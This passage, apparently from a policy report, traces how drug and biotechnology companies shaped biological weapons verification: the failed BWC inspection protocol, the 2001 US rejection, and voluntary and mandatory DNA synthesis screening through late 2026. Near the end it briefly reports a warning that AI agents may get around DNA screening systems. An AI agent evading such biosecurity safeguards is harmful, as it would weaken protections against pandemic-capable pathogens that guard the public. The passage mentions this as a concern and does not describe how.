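The delay also gave other governments an excuse. Iran was late with its own declaration, and the United States could not credibly object. The result was nearly the opposite of what the large chemical companies had proposed in 1991. They had wanted inspections shared among more plants in more countries, but for three years the country with the world's largest chemical industry left its share of inspections to other countries.

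## Drug and biotechnology companies and the failed inspection protocol for biological weapons

While American officials argued over how to open chemical plants to the OPCW, diplomats in Geneva were designing a similar inspection system for biology. BWC members had good reason to want one. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet Union had run an offensive biological weapons program for twenty years, and in 1995 it emerged that Iraq had run one too. More than 50 governments took part in the negotiations on the BWC protocol, which began in January 1995. When the United States rejected the draft in July 2001, some critics blamed American drug companies, but the Pentagon and the CIA also had secrets to protect.

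### What the protocol would have required

In March 2001 the chairman of the talks, the Hungarian ambassador Tibor Tóth, presented a complete 210-page text, with his own compromises on the points still in dispute. The protocol would have created an international organization to collect declarations, visit declared sites and investigate suspected violations.

The protocol would have required governments to declare any offensive program they had run between 1946 and joining the BWC, and their recent defensive work. Each year they would also have declared their current biodefense programs, their maximum-containment laboratories, most vaccine plants, and sites that did certain kinds of work with listed germs and toxins. Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The Composite Protocol Text*, noted that Tóth had left out sites of little relevance, such as high-containment laboratories smaller than 100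 square meters. Some plants that sold other products made by microbes would have had to give only general information and would have been exempt from random visits at least until the protocol's first review conference.

The organization could have made up to 120 non-challenge visits a year. Normally, 60 to 90 of these would have been to declared sites picked at random, to check that the declarations matched what the sites were doing. Others would have helped governments that asked for advice. No country would have received more than seven random visits a year, and no site more than three in five years. According to *The Expansion of the Biological Weapons Convention* (Paris, 2002), the host government would have had 14 days' notice and could have decided how much the visitors saw.

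Random visits would have been rare. *The Strengthened BTWC Protocol*, Dando's 1998 paper on what an earlier draft meant for industry, estimated that governments would declare 1,600 to 3,200 sites worldwide. With 2,400 sites and 90 random visits a year, the average site would receive one about every 27 years. The 1998 draft would have limited each visit to 48 hours and a team of four to six people, although negotiators had not yet agreed on those numbers.

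Clarification visits were meant to resolve doubts about a declaration. Suppose a government declared a vaccine plant but left out its large fermenters. Another government, or the head of the organization, could ask why. If the answer was unsatisfactory and the host did not offer a visit, the organization's Executive Council could order one without anyone having to accuse the host of making weapons.

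An investigation would have required such an accusation. A field investigation would have examined the scene of a suspected biological attack or a suspicious disease outbreak, such as the 1979 anthrax outbreak near a secret military institute in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. A facility investigation, the protocol's version of a challenge inspection, would have examined a particular site, declared or not.

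### Why a drug plant has more to lose from a visit

Makers of bulk chemicals such as phosgene can often license their technology, but a biotechnology company may depend on a single strain of bacteria that it has spent years engineering. Tucker cited a valuation of more than $1 billion for the DNA sequences in the microbe that produces human insulin.

Microbes also reproduce, so a few stolen cells may be enough for a competitor to grow as many as it needs. A stolen drop of phosgene, by contrast, would reveal almost nothing. The competitor would still have to learn the right nutrients, temperature and purification steps, but an expert might pick up some of those by walking through the plant. Small chemical companies with unusual processes had similar worries about revealing them.

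The 1998 draft addressed part of this problem. During a visit, inspectors could take samples only if the company offered them, and the company's staff would do the sampling. Inspectors would also be escorted, so taking the strain without the company's consent would have been hard.

Drug companies also feared for their reputations. Gillian Woollett, the PhRMA official responsible for biotechnology, listed unwarranted damage to companies' good names as one of PhRMA's main concerns, along with the loss of trade secrets and expensive new regulations (*Industry's Role, Concerns, and Interests*, 1998). A vaccine maker relies on the trust of doctors and parents, and news that weapons inspectors had visited its plant could damage that trust even if they found nothing.

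Dando thought these fears were exaggerated. Health and safety regulators already inspected drug plants often, and the CWC already allowed challenge inspections of the same plants. He also interviewed scientists in the American industry, who knew little about the negotiations but supported the measures under discussion. He concluded that considerations other than trade secrets strongly influenced the industry leaders' position.

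His comparison with domestic regulators is only partly convincing, because an international inspector who sold secrets would be harder to prosecute. The scientists he interviewed may also have been less worried than their bosses because they would not have to answer to shareholders if a strain were stolen.

### The Russian visit to Pfizer

In September 1992, the United States, Britain and Russia signed a joint statement on biological weapons, under which they visited one another's sites. American and British officials went to four sites in Russia in 1993 and 1994, but the Russians kept them out of suspicious areas. In February 1994, a Russian team visited a Pfizer plant in Indiana. The State Department coordinated the visit poorly, which left the drug industry warier of international inspections.

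The visit must have looked like a bad deal to other companies. Pfizer had admitted officials from a country that had recently confessed to a huge violation of the BWC, and the United States was not getting equivalent access in return. By 1996 the three governments had abandoned the process.

But it was a poor guide to what the protocol would involve. The visitors worked for a foreign government and came under a political deal between three countries. Under the protocol, inspectors would have been permanent staff of an international organization, bound by confidentiality rules that negotiators had not begun to write in February 1994.

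### What PhRMA would accept

PhRMA's executive committee endorsed the aims of the BWC in May 1996 and said a protocol could help reduce the threat. The association then set out its conditions in a white paper. The table compares its positions with Tóth's 2001 text.

| Issue | PhRMA's position | Tóth's text |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations | In favor | Required every year |
| Random visits | Opposed | Normally 60 to 90 a year worldwide |
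| Clarification visits | Opposed | Allowed, and the Executive Council could order one |
| Facility investigations | In favor, if three quarters of the Council approved | Allowed, if a simple majority of those voting approved |
| Managed access | The inspected company decides what is secret | The host government has the final say over access |
| Choice of inspectors | The host government must find each one acceptable | The host government can exclude inspectors by nationality |

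The white paper also said that the drug industry had no part to play in the BWC's provisions on sharing technology, which many developing countries cared about most.

PhRMA was far from rejecting all verification, though it did not get everything it wanted. Its position was closer to Tóth's text on investigations than on visits. On managed access, the two differed mainly over whether the company or its government would decide, which American law could have settled without changing the protocol.

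PhRMA had poor relations with the American government. According to Tucker, the staff of the National Security Council, which coordinates policy for the president, wanted a more intrusive system than PhRMA and the Defense, Energy and Commerce departments did. The dispute left American negotiators without a position for three years. In September 1997 PhRMA representatives met the council's staff and insisted that the government adopt a position that would protect the companies' secrets.

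The deadlock ended in January 1998, when a confrontation with Iraq over weapons inspections made American inaction in Geneva embarrassing. The Clinton administration ruled out random visits but proposed clarification visits that a host could not refuse. It had not consulted PhRMA, although American negotiators had brought chemical companies into the CWC talks as early as 1978.

That July the United States circulated a paper in Geneva on clarification visits. PhRMA, the Biotechnology Industry Organization and the Animal Health Institute, which represented animal medicine makers, wrote to the administration asking it to withdraw the paper. They called such a visit a "low-hurdle challenge inspection," because a company would get the same bad publicity as from a challenge inspection without anyone having to present evidence against it. Seachrist reported in BioWorld Today that the associations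 had heard nothing for six weeks when the United States formally introduced the paper.

One industry complaint, a practical one, was about proposals that would have required a company to declare exactly how many fermenters it had. An industry source told Seachrist that no company could guarantee that number on a given day. An honest mistake could therefore bring inspectors to the plant. The source added that companies would have a reason to declare as little as possible, which would defeat the purpose of declarations.

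### Green-light and red-light voting

Governments also disagreed about how to start an investigation. Under a "green-light" rule, it goes ahead only if enough members of the Executive Council vote for it. Under a "red-light" rule, it goes ahead unless enough members vote to stop it, as with challenge inspections under the CWC.

Tóth's text gave the Council 51 members, so a three-quarters majority would take 39 votes. The table shows what would happen to a request if every member voted.

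| Votes for and against | Red light: three quarters can block | Green light: simple majority must approve | PhRMA's green light: three quarters must approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 for, 39 against | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| 13 for, 38 against | Goes ahead | Blocked | Blocked |
| 26 for, 25 against | Goes ahead | Goes ahead | Blocked |
| 38 for, 13 against | Goes ahead | Goes ahead | Blocked |
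| 39 for, 12 against | Goes ahead | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |

Thirteen members could force an investigation under the red-light rule but block one under PhRMA's. Abstentions would also count against a request under PhRMA's rule. If 20 members voted for an investigation, 10 voted against and 21 abstained, Tóth's rule would allow it because only votes for and against counted. PhRMA's rule would require three quarters of all members, or 39 votes, so the request would fall 19 short.

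PhRMA argued that a high voting threshold would require something like probable cause, which it assumed nobody could ever show against a legitimate company. But Council members might not base their votes on the evidence. A government hiding a weapons plant could block an inspection with the support of only 13 members, however strong the case against it, so the rule would protect that plant just as it would protect an honest vaccine maker.

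Under Tóth's rules, if a country said that someone had attacked it with biological weapons and asked for an investigation on its own territory, the investigation would go ahead unless three quarters of the members voting objected. Facility investigations, which mattered most to companies, would need approval by a simple majority. The United States had proposed that rule in January 1998, but PhRMA had wanted a different one.

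### Whether random visits would catch anyone

The industry also argued that random visits would not work, because companies would know about them well in advance and a cheat could flush the equipment with bleach before the inspectors arrived. The United States and Japan added that a government was far more likely to make weapons at a secret site than at one it had declared.

Supporters of the protocol replied that inspections were partly meant to force weapons work out of declared sites. Dando quoted Douglas MacEachin, a former deputy director for intelligence at the CIA, who thought that the best way to hide a weapons program was to put it inside a legitimate one. A vaccine plant already has the fermenters, the germs and a reason to buy large amounts of nutrients. The prospect of inspections would force a cheating government to move the work to an undeclared site, where it would have to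 hide the equipment and purchases as well as their purpose.

Bleach would not remove all the evidence, either. In Iraq, UN inspectors auditing records found that the government could not account for 17 tons of imported culture medium, the nutrients used to grow bacteria, which was strong circumstantial evidence of a weapons program. But those inspectors had broad powers, which the UN had imposed on a defeated country. Under Tóth's text, the host could decide which records visitors saw during a random visit, so a host that was cheating could withhold the incriminating ones.

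Random visits would probably have made cheating at declared sites somewhat riskier and more expensive, but would rarely have proved anything. Many of the protections that made the visits tolerable to companies and military laboratories also made them less useful. By demanding managed access, industry helped create the weak system that American officials later dismissed as ineffective. But several governments, including China, Pakistan and Russia, wanted even tighter limits on access.

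### The joint paper with the Federation of American Scientists

PhRMA did find some common ground with the protocol's supporters. In August 2000, members of its BWC subcommittee published a joint paper with members of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), which had campaigned for a strong protocol. *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States*, by Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues, had seven authors, including Woollett and a senior manager of vaccine production at Merck.

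FAS and the industry both supported annual declarations, challenge investigations and managed access during all on-site activities. They disagreed about random and clarification visits. FAS considered them essential, while the industry thought the risk to secrets and reputations outweighed the visits' value.

The paper's main contribution was a list of five points for the American law that would carry out the protocol:

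- The law should support clear rules on managed access, including its limits.
- At private sites, the site manager should make decisions about managed access, not the government.
- Companies should help prepare the declarations about their plants and approve them before submission.
- The government should tell the owners of declared plants who had been nominated as inspectors, and invite their comments.
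- The law should define confidential information as ordinary business contracts do, and everyone taking part in a visit should sign a confidentiality agreement.

Most of these points would have weakened the inspection system only slightly. The rule on site managers could have weakened it more, because a manager might refuse access that the government would have allowed. But American officials had refused compromises that chemical companies would have accepted, so giving managers control could also have made some visits easier.

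The paper predicted that such a law would ease companies' concerns and increase their support for the protocol. The two groups still disagreed about visits, so the paper did not endorse the draft. But it showed that committed supporters of inspections could accept solutions to many of the industry's worries about secrecy.

### What European governments and companies accepted

Most European governments, especially Britain's, wanted random visits, as did Australia, Canada, New Zealand and South Africa. They thought challenge inspections alone would be too rare and politically difficult to keep countries honest in their declarations. In January 1998 Sweden proposed 50 random visits a year, shared equally among five regions. Developing countries preferred to allocate visits by the number of sites each country declared, which would have sent most visits to the West.

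European governments also tested visits at real sites. The United Kingdom described one in *Report of a visit to a pharmaceutical research facility* (1998), and Denmark, Finland, Iceland, Norway and Sweden described another in *Report of a trial random visit to a biopharmaceutical production facility* (1998). Austria held an international trial in August 1998 (Austria, 1998). Switzerland's *Report on a trial inspection based on a random visit* (1999) covers a trial at a vaccine plant.

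The European Union was still prepared to accept Tóth's text in 2001, so these trials had not turned it against visits. The trials also suggest that some European companies were willing to take part. In 1999 a bill in the US Congress called for similar trials at American plants, but in 2001 arms control specialists were still urging governments to hold more.

Britain also used its presidency of the European Union to hold a seminar for drug companies in Brussels in May 1998. Austria and Britain told them that each EU country would probably have to declare tens of sites rather than hundreds. Graham Pearson wrote in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention* (2001), an issue of the CBW Conventions Bulletin, that European industry accepted that visits would be rare and much less intrusive than those of existing regulators. Pearson was a prominent supporter of the protocol, so he may have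 overstated the companies' enthusiasm. Even so, drug companies in Europe do not seem to have fought random visits as hard as PhRMA did.

### The American rejection of July 25, 2001

The negotiators met again on July 23, 2001, hoping to finish before a BWC review conference in November. Over the first two days, speakers for more than 50 of the roughly 55 participating countries supported using Tóth's text as the basis for a final agreement. On the third day, the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced that the United States could not support the text "even with changes."

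Mahley said the protocol would not improve the ability to verify compliance and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. The State Department added that the protocol could weaken controls on exports of dual-use materials.

When reporters asked about lobbying by drug and biotechnology companies, Mahley said it was "incorrect" to call lobbying the basis for the decision (*Mahley News Conference on Biological Weapons Protocol*, 2001). He said all the relevant agencies had judged whether the protocol would meet American security goals at an acceptable cost, and he acknowledged that this included the cost to the drug industry.

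Mahley also said that the United States had believed since 1991 that no one could verify compliance with the BWC, and that he had made the same objections under President Clinton. He objected less to challenge investigations than to the rest of the text, but did not think they would be effective as part of this protocol.

Supporters of the protocol were furious. *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001) argued that several American objections had no basis in the protocol's text. It also counted about 16 American working papers among the more than 450 that governments had submitted since 1995, compared with 44 from Britain and 78 from South Africa. The count is a crude measure of effort, but it fits Tucker's account of a delegation that spent years without instructions.

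Pearson answered the objection about trade secrets in his own article, writing that declarations would not have required any confidential business information and that the protocol protected such information better than the CWC did. American sites would have received at most seven random visits a year. He also corrected Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy secretary of defense, who had said the protocol would allow "Libyan and Iraqi inspectors to start poking around American pharmaceutical companies." Visitors would have worked for the international organization, not their home governments, and the United States could have excluded particular nationalities.

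Pearson's case was weaker on verification. He argued that a protocol creating declarations, visits and investigations must add something, because the BWC had none of them. Mahley accepted that the protocol would produce information but doubted that anyone could use it to judge whether a country was complying. Pearson thought the protocol would help clear up doubts about former Soviet military sites. But Russia had already kept American and British visitors out of suspicious areas, and the protocol would have left Russia with the final say over access.

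The other countries could have tried to continue without the United States, as Pearson urged, but the session ended on August 17 without even an agreed report on its proceedings.

### Secret biodefense work at the Pentagon and the CIA

On September 4, 2001, The New York Times revealed that the United States had been running secret projects to study biological weapons. One was a plan to reproduce a more dangerous strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had made. In others, officials built a germ factory from commercially available parts, and built and tested a germ bomb based on a Soviet design. Administration officials told the newspaper that the need to keep such projects secret was a significant reason for rejecting the protocol.

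The Pentagon and the CIA both had secret biodefense research that the protocol might have exposed, because it would have required governments to summarize their biodefense programs every year and declare many of the sites involved. Some of this research involved a bomb, which would have been especially awkward to explain because the BWC's exception for protective work covers germs and toxins, but not weapons designed to deliver them for hostile use.

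Pearson replied that declarations would not have required national security information and that the protocol expressly allowed defensive research. He also argued that the newspaper's revelations would have done less damage if the United States had already declared the projects. He may be right, but he partly concedes the administration's point, because declaring the projects would have given up at least some of the secrecy that officials wanted to keep.

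### How much the drug industry caused

Several facts support blaming the industry for the protocol's failure. PhRMA had opposed random visits for years, the administration cited trade secrets when it rejected the protocol, and the Commerce Department shared the companies' concerns. Mahley's denial isn't strong evidence either way, since no government would want to admit that it had abandoned an arms control agreement to please drug companies.

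The officials who spoke to The New York Times are more credible because they admitted something embarrassing. Blaming trade secrets would have been easier for them than explaining why the United States had built a germ bomb.

The way the administration rejected the protocol also suggests that it was not acting mainly for the industry. PhRMA supported declarations and challenge investigations, and objected mainly to visits and the voting rule. The administration could have demanded changes on those points and threatened to walk out if it did not get them. Instead, Mahley said that no changes could fix the text. Other countries might have refused such demands, but the administration's objections went well beyond PhRMA's.

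The industry had not always gotten its way, either. The Clinton administration adopted a position in 1998 without consulting PhRMA and then went ahead with clarification visits over the objections of three trade associations. The George W. Bush administration may have been more sympathetic, but the Pentagon itself had opposed an intrusive system since the first years of the talks.

The industry's influence was probably greatest in the years before the United States rejected the protocol in 2001. It added to the pressure for limits that made the protocol less effective, and its opposition meant that officials who wanted to reject the text had little to fear from American business. Tucker had warned in 1998 that PhRMA's poor relations with the government could keep the Senate from approving the protocol, so the companies might have mattered much more if the administration had signed it. But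 the decision to reject it was the government's, and the Pentagon and the CIA would still have had reasons to oppose the protocol even if the drug companies had supported it.

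## Biotechnology companies and biological weapons controls since 2001

Nothing has replaced the inspection system that the United States rejected in 2001. Companies and governments have instead put much of their effort into DNA synthesis screening, in which firms that make DNA to order check each order and who placed it. Suppliers began screening voluntarily, and some of the largest now want Congress to make it compulsory for their competitors too. Screening can make it harder for a terrorist to obtain a virus, but it does little to show whether a government is complying with the BWC.

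### The trial inspections that industry scientists designed

In 2004 a group of 14 experts, most of them veterans of the drug and biotechnology industries, tried to show that inspections could work. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, convened the group with a grant from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). The group included current or former employees of AstraZeneca, Merck and GlaxoSmithKline, two former weapons inspectors, and Will Carpenter, who had led the CMA's work on the CWC. CSIS's *Resuscitating the Bioweapons Ban* (2004) sets out their plan.

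The experts complained that officials and companies kept calling the BWC unverifiable without having tested the claim. They wanted American drug and biotechnology plants to host trial inspections, as chemical plants had done before the CWC. In each trial, inspectors would spend about five days on site. They would tour the plant, examine its collection of microbes, read its records and interview its staff, then check the answers against one another.

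The method relied on noticing things that made no sense for a legitimate business. Suppose a company says that a plant makes an animal vaccine, but the plant buys three times as much culture medium as the vaccine needs. There might be an innocent explanation, such as a run of failed batches, so the inspectors would look for signs of those failures in the production records, waste records and accounts, and interview staff about them separately. A company hiding a weapons program would have to falsify all of these records consistently and get its staff to give the same false explanation.

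Companies could black out confidential data that had nothing to do with the treaty. Inspectors would automatically sample only the final product, which would help companies protect valuable production strains. Sampling only the final product would also prove less, because a plant could make a genuine vaccine one month and anthrax the next. The experts hoped to use the trials to work out rules for sampling earlier in the production process.

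They expected factories to be easier to judge than development laboratories. A factory repeats the same process with every batch, so a change stands out, while development work changes all the time. The BWC also doesn't ban research, so inspectors would have to decide where research ended and development began. Carpenter said that, compared with a nuclear treaty, a chemical treaty would be 10 to 100 times as hard to monitor, and a biological treaty 100 to 1,000 times as hard.

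The group found at least 16 similarities between its trials and the inspections that drug companies already accepted from the US Food and Drug Administration. It judged that the trials would be more burdensome only because the team would be larger and the visit might be longer. But the trial inspectors would have been experts from industry, universities and government who had signed the plant's confidentiality agreement. Even a successful trial would not have shown how companies would react to a team that included people from rival economies.

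The plan does not seem to have led to any trials. A 1999 law already required the US government to hold such trials at company, government and university sites, but CSIS reported that the Clinton and Bush administrations had both ignored it. The experts did not speak for the drug industry. Several had retired or moved to universities, and they still had to persuade companies to volunteer. Still, their proposal shows that some people who knew drug plants well thought routine inspections would be tolerable, although PhRMA had opposed all visits not prompted by an accusation.

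### How a supplier checks a DNA order

In 2002, scientists built poliovirus from chemically made DNA, without starting from a natural sample of the virus. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) write in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* that this showed DNA synthesis was dual-use. Laboratories now routinely order DNA online by sending a supplier the sequence they want, and use it to develop drugs, vaccines and crops. Someone with enough skill could also use it to assemble a dangerous virus or give a harmless microbe the gene for a toxin.

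A supplier that screens its orders checks both the sequence and the customer. Suppose a customer orders a gene that closely matches part of the gene for botulinum toxin. The supplier's software compares the order with a database of sequences from dangerous germs and toxins, and flags the match. An expert then judges whether the match matters, since harmless organisms share many stretches of DNA with dangerous ones. If it does, the supplier asks who the customer is and what the gene is for. A vaccine maker registered to work with the toxin can answer easily, but someone with no laboratory or employer probably can't. In that case, the supplier refuses the order and may report it to the authorities.

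The software is fairly cheap, and some of it is free. Skilled staff to review doubtful orders cost more. Hovde, Weathers and Franz (2026), who argue for compulsory screening in *Competitive Compliance*, reported that nearly all the suppliers and scientists they interviewed said the biggest burden was not knowing how much screening was enough. Suppliers could not tell whether they were spending more than their competitors, and scientists could not predict which orders a supplier would question or what documents it would want.

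### How the voluntary protocol began

In 2006 a reporter for The Guardian ordered a fragment of smallpox DNA and had it delivered to a London apartment. The fragment was harmless by itself, but the story embarrassed the industry. *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), a paper from the American research consortium EBRC, describes the attention that screening of DNA orders received afterwards.

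Five suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed to screen orders and customers under a common, voluntary protocol. They had about 80 percent of the world's gene synthesis capacity, according to the consortium's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*. A common standard was useful because a customer refused by one company could otherwise try another. The US government published its first screening guidance in 2010, which was also voluntary.

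Mehta and Hopkins (2026) write in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that suppliers acted out of concern about their reputations and future regulation as well as biological weapons. Chemical companies had similar motives when they began to support a weapons ban. But they accepted outside inspectors, while DNA suppliers promised to police themselves, and for years no government checked whether the suppliers did it well.

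Hovde and colleagues report that experts estimate 20 percent of synthetic DNA orders still go unscreened. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) report in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* that there are more than 700 known suppliers worldwide, and that only a small fraction of them have screening an outsider can identify. Both figures could be right, because a few large companies fill most orders and some small ones may screen without advertising it. The number of suppliers is probably the better guide to the risk from a determined buyer, who needs to find only one that doesn't screen.

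### Why large suppliers want binding rules

In early 2026, Republican Senator Tom Cotton and Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill directing the Commerce Department to make DNA suppliers screen their orders and customers. *Cotton, Klobuchar Introduce Bill to Establish Federal Biotech Security Framework* (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, 2026) lists endorsements from Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, two of the four companies that control much of the bulk market. It also lists Ginkgo Bioworks, another biotechnology company, and Aclid, which sells screening services and would gain customers from a mandate.

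An open letter in June went further and asked Congress to make suppliers keep records of their orders, so that investigators could trace a threat that had passed the initial check. The heads of Twist and Ansa Biotechnologies signed it, as did James Diggans, who chairs the board of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and is a Twist vice president. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also signed, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), although the mandate would apply mainly to another industry's product.

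Suppliers that already screen have a commercial reason to want a law. They pay for expert reviewers and sometimes turn away customers, while a competitor that skips screening can charge less and deliver faster. Hovde and colleagues heard from researchers that American biotechnology companies were sending more of their cheap, bulk orders to China. Only one Chinese supplier had declared that it followed the US government's screening framework. A binding American rule would make the other Chinese suppliers screen or lose their American customers.

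This may exaggerate the difference between American and Chinese companies. Mehta and Hopkins note that BGI and Tsingke, two major Chinese suppliers, take part in the consortium and say they screen. A company that has not signed up to an American framework may still follow the industry's own protocol, although outsiders have few ways to check.

Suppliers also share a reputation, so a careful company would suffer from a careless competitor's mistake. Chemical manufacturers had the same problem after the Iraqi and Libyan scandals. Hovde and colleagues report that people in the DNA industry fear a near miss could do as much damage as an attack if the public thought a DNA company had contributed to it.

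Mehta and Hopkins warn that regulation could entrench the largest companies, because they can handle compliance more easily. Steve Forbes made a similar argument about the CWC in 1997. Hovde and colleagues reply that free software keeps costs low, that the four big suppliers compete fiercely with one another, and that smaller ones survive by making unusual or difficult sequences. These small companies often already know their customers because they work closely with them.

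The reply is reasonable, but it weakens the argument about unfair competition. If screening costs so little that a small company need not worry about it, a competitor that skips it can't be saving much. The same paper also says that large companies can spread the fixed costs over more orders, which is the advantage critics have in mind. Its evidence of industry support comes from companies and scientists who had already publicly supported legislation, so small suppliers that dislike the idea may not have been asked.

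I suspect the large suppliers care more about uncertainty and reputation than about the price of the software. A law would define how much screening was enough and give them a defense if something went wrong. It would also save them from following different rules in each state, since legislators in California and New York had introduced their own screening bills.

### What governments required by late 2026

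The United States has relied on its buying power to get suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen orders. Under a 2024 framework, federally funded researchers were to buy only from suppliers that did so, but suppliers certified their own compliance. In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. The White House published the new policy on November 5, 2026, 15 months after that deadline, and it will take full effect in October 2027.

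NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a policy under which researchers with federal life sciences funding may buy DNA only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the units that make up DNA, using a system that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also check their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will test the suppliers with simulated attacks instead of relying on their assurances. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years.

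The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, which let a laboratory make its own DNA. New machines must run only jobs that a verified screening system has authorized, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST sets.

Private buyers are the largest gap in screening. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, an estimated 25 percent of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. A supplier that sells to both federally funded and private buyers may decide to screen everyone, but one that sells only to private buyers has little reason to pay for screening.

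*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report on the policy, includes other objections from American experts. Kevin Esvelt of MIT pointed out that an attacker might buy pieces of DNA from several suppliers, each too short for the rule to cover. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that benchtop machines already in use are exempt, and that people can modify DNA without synthesizing it from scratch. Drew Endy of Stanford doubted that NIST would have enough money to meet all the policy's requirements in time. All three still thought screening was worthwhile.

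The table shows the main measures outside the 2024 framework. The entries for other countries come from Mehta and Hopkins and describe the position in early 2026.

| Place | Measure | Who would have to screen | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | National policy, November 2026 | Suppliers of federally funded researchers | Full effect in October 2027 |
| United States | Cotton and Klobuchar's bill, S. 3741 | DNA suppliers generally, including those with only private customers | Introduced in January 2026 |
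| United Kingdom | Screening guidance, October 2024 | Nobody; the guidance is voluntary | Published |
| European Union | Proposed Biotech Act, December 2025 | Every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU | Adoption expected in 2027 |
| New Zealand | Gene Technology Bill | DNA suppliers | Stalled over rules on genetically modified organisms |

The European proposal is the strictest of these. National authorities would audit suppliers and could fine them up to 5 percent of their worldwide annual revenue. The U.S. House of Representatives has its own bill, H.R. 10197, introduced on August 31 and sent to the Energy and Commerce Committee (PolicySoup, *H.R. 10197 (119th)*, 2026). Both American bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends in early January 2027, and NTI is already urging the next Congress to combine them.

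American rules can reach well beyond the United States, because foreign suppliers must follow them to keep American customers. Mehta and Hopkins think a rule for the whole American market could affect roughly half of the world's orders. The CWC's restrictions on trade with non-members similarly put pressure on governments, but a foreign supplier can comply with an American rule even if its own government does nothing.

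### The working group on strengthening the BWC

Governments have meanwhile gone back to discussing the treaty itself. The working group that BWC members set up in 2022 is due to make recommendations to a review conference in 2027, and it covers seven areas:

- international cooperation and assistance
- scientific and technological developments
- confidence-building and transparency
- compliance and verification
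- national laws and other measures to carry out the treaty
- help for a country that suffers a biological attack, and preparation for one
- organization and finances

The Nuclear Threat Initiative reported that delegates at the August 2026 session made progress on a body that would review science and technology for the treaty's members. They worked out details such as how often it would report. Such a body is a much less sensitive subject than inspections, because it can describe what new techniques make possible without accusing anyone of using them.

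Delegates remained far apart on transfer controls, the rules on exporting biological materials, equipment and expertise. Some governments wanted easier access for peaceful purposes, while others insisted on their right to block any export that might help a weapons program. The outcome could determine which countries companies can sell fermenters or synthetic DNA to. The same dispute arose in 2001, when the State Department objected that the BWC protocol could weaken export controls and PhRMA wanted no part in the treaty's provisions on sharing technology.

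The group's chairman, Brazilian ambassador Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer, repeatedly warned delegates that time was short. UN Secretary-General António Guterres addressed the final session by video on December 7. According to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026), he said the treaty still had no permanent scientific body and no way to verify compliance. Members had asked the group to address much the same weaknesses four years earlier.

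Companies seem to have played little part in these talks. The Nuclear Threat Initiative discusses what nonprofit groups, scientists and universities can contribute, but does not mention industry. No drug or biotechnology association seems to have published demands on verification like those PhRMA made in the 1990s, and there is no obvious equivalent of the forum through which chemical companies advised negotiators in Geneva.

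Companies have probably stayed silent partly because they have nothing specific to oppose. PhRMA objected to random visits once negotiators had drafted rules for them, but the working group has not drafted an inspection system. The industry's silence is therefore poor evidence that it would now accept one. DNA suppliers have put their public effort into national legislation, where lawmakers are writing rules that will affect their sales.

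### Whether company screening can replace verification

Screening is designed to stop people who need to buy DNA from a company. Hovde and colleagues cite Esvelt's estimate that about 30,000 people have the skills to assemble a pandemic-capable virus from scratch. A supplier's refusal could be a serious obstacle for one of these people acting alone, but a government can buy or build its own synthesizers and use them without anyone's permission.

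A government that wants biological weapons may not need synthetic DNA. The Soviet and Iraqi weapons programs grew natural germs such as anthrax, and a government that already has a culture can grow more. Screening DNA orders would not reveal what is in its fermenters.

Even when a government does order from a commercial supplier, it is likely to pass the customer checks, because a state laboratory that studies dangerous germs has staff, permits and a plausible reason for its order. Hovde and colleagues suggest letting researchers at registered institutions skip some future checks, which makes sense if the aim is to catch terrorists. But both the Soviet Union and Iraq hid weapons work behind legitimate activity, and a weapons program hidden in a registered laboratory could skip the same checks.

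Screening also depends on a kind of secrecy that would undermine a treaty. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026), by staff at the nonprofit Sentinel Bio, sets a goal of having more than 80 percent of suppliers screen both orders and customers by 2030. With 700 suppliers, that could still leave almost 140 that did not. The group therefore wants to keep attackers from finding out which suppliers might let an order through. This secrecy is sensible for screening, but governments trying to reassure one another need to know who is checking what.

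The technology may weaken screening even against individuals. Joshua and colleagues warn that screening only gene-length orders is no longer adequate, because new methods can assemble genes from short fragments, and that AI agents may be able to get around many current screening systems. They are working on better software and on screening shorter fragments, but say they might shift their effort elsewhere if screening stops being a reliable safeguard.

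Binding rules would fix some of the faults of self-regulation, because NIST or a European regulator could test whether suppliers detect dangerous orders. The rules would also help governments meet their duty under Article IV of the BWC to prevent biological weapons work on their territory. But these regulators answer to the governments whose compliance a treaty would need to verify.

Suppliers' records could still help international inspectors. In Iraq, UN inspectors found some of their best evidence by comparing imports of culture medium with the amount Iraq could account for. DNA suppliers will soon hold eight years of comparable data on their customers. Under the new American policy, however, reports of suspicious orders go to domestic authorities such as the FBI. Mehta and Hopkins note that mistrust between the United States and China already makes it hard to share such information across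 borders, and the BWC has no inspectors to receive it.

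## Why chemical plants got inspections and biological plants did not

The OPCW plans about 200 inspections of commercial chemical sites a year, while no international body routinely checks drug or vaccine plants for biological weapons. The usual explanations are the technology, what companies stood to lose, what governments wanted to hide, and the order of events. Some of these predict the same result for both treaties, so they can't by themselves explain why the results differed.

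### How easily outsiders can spot weapons work

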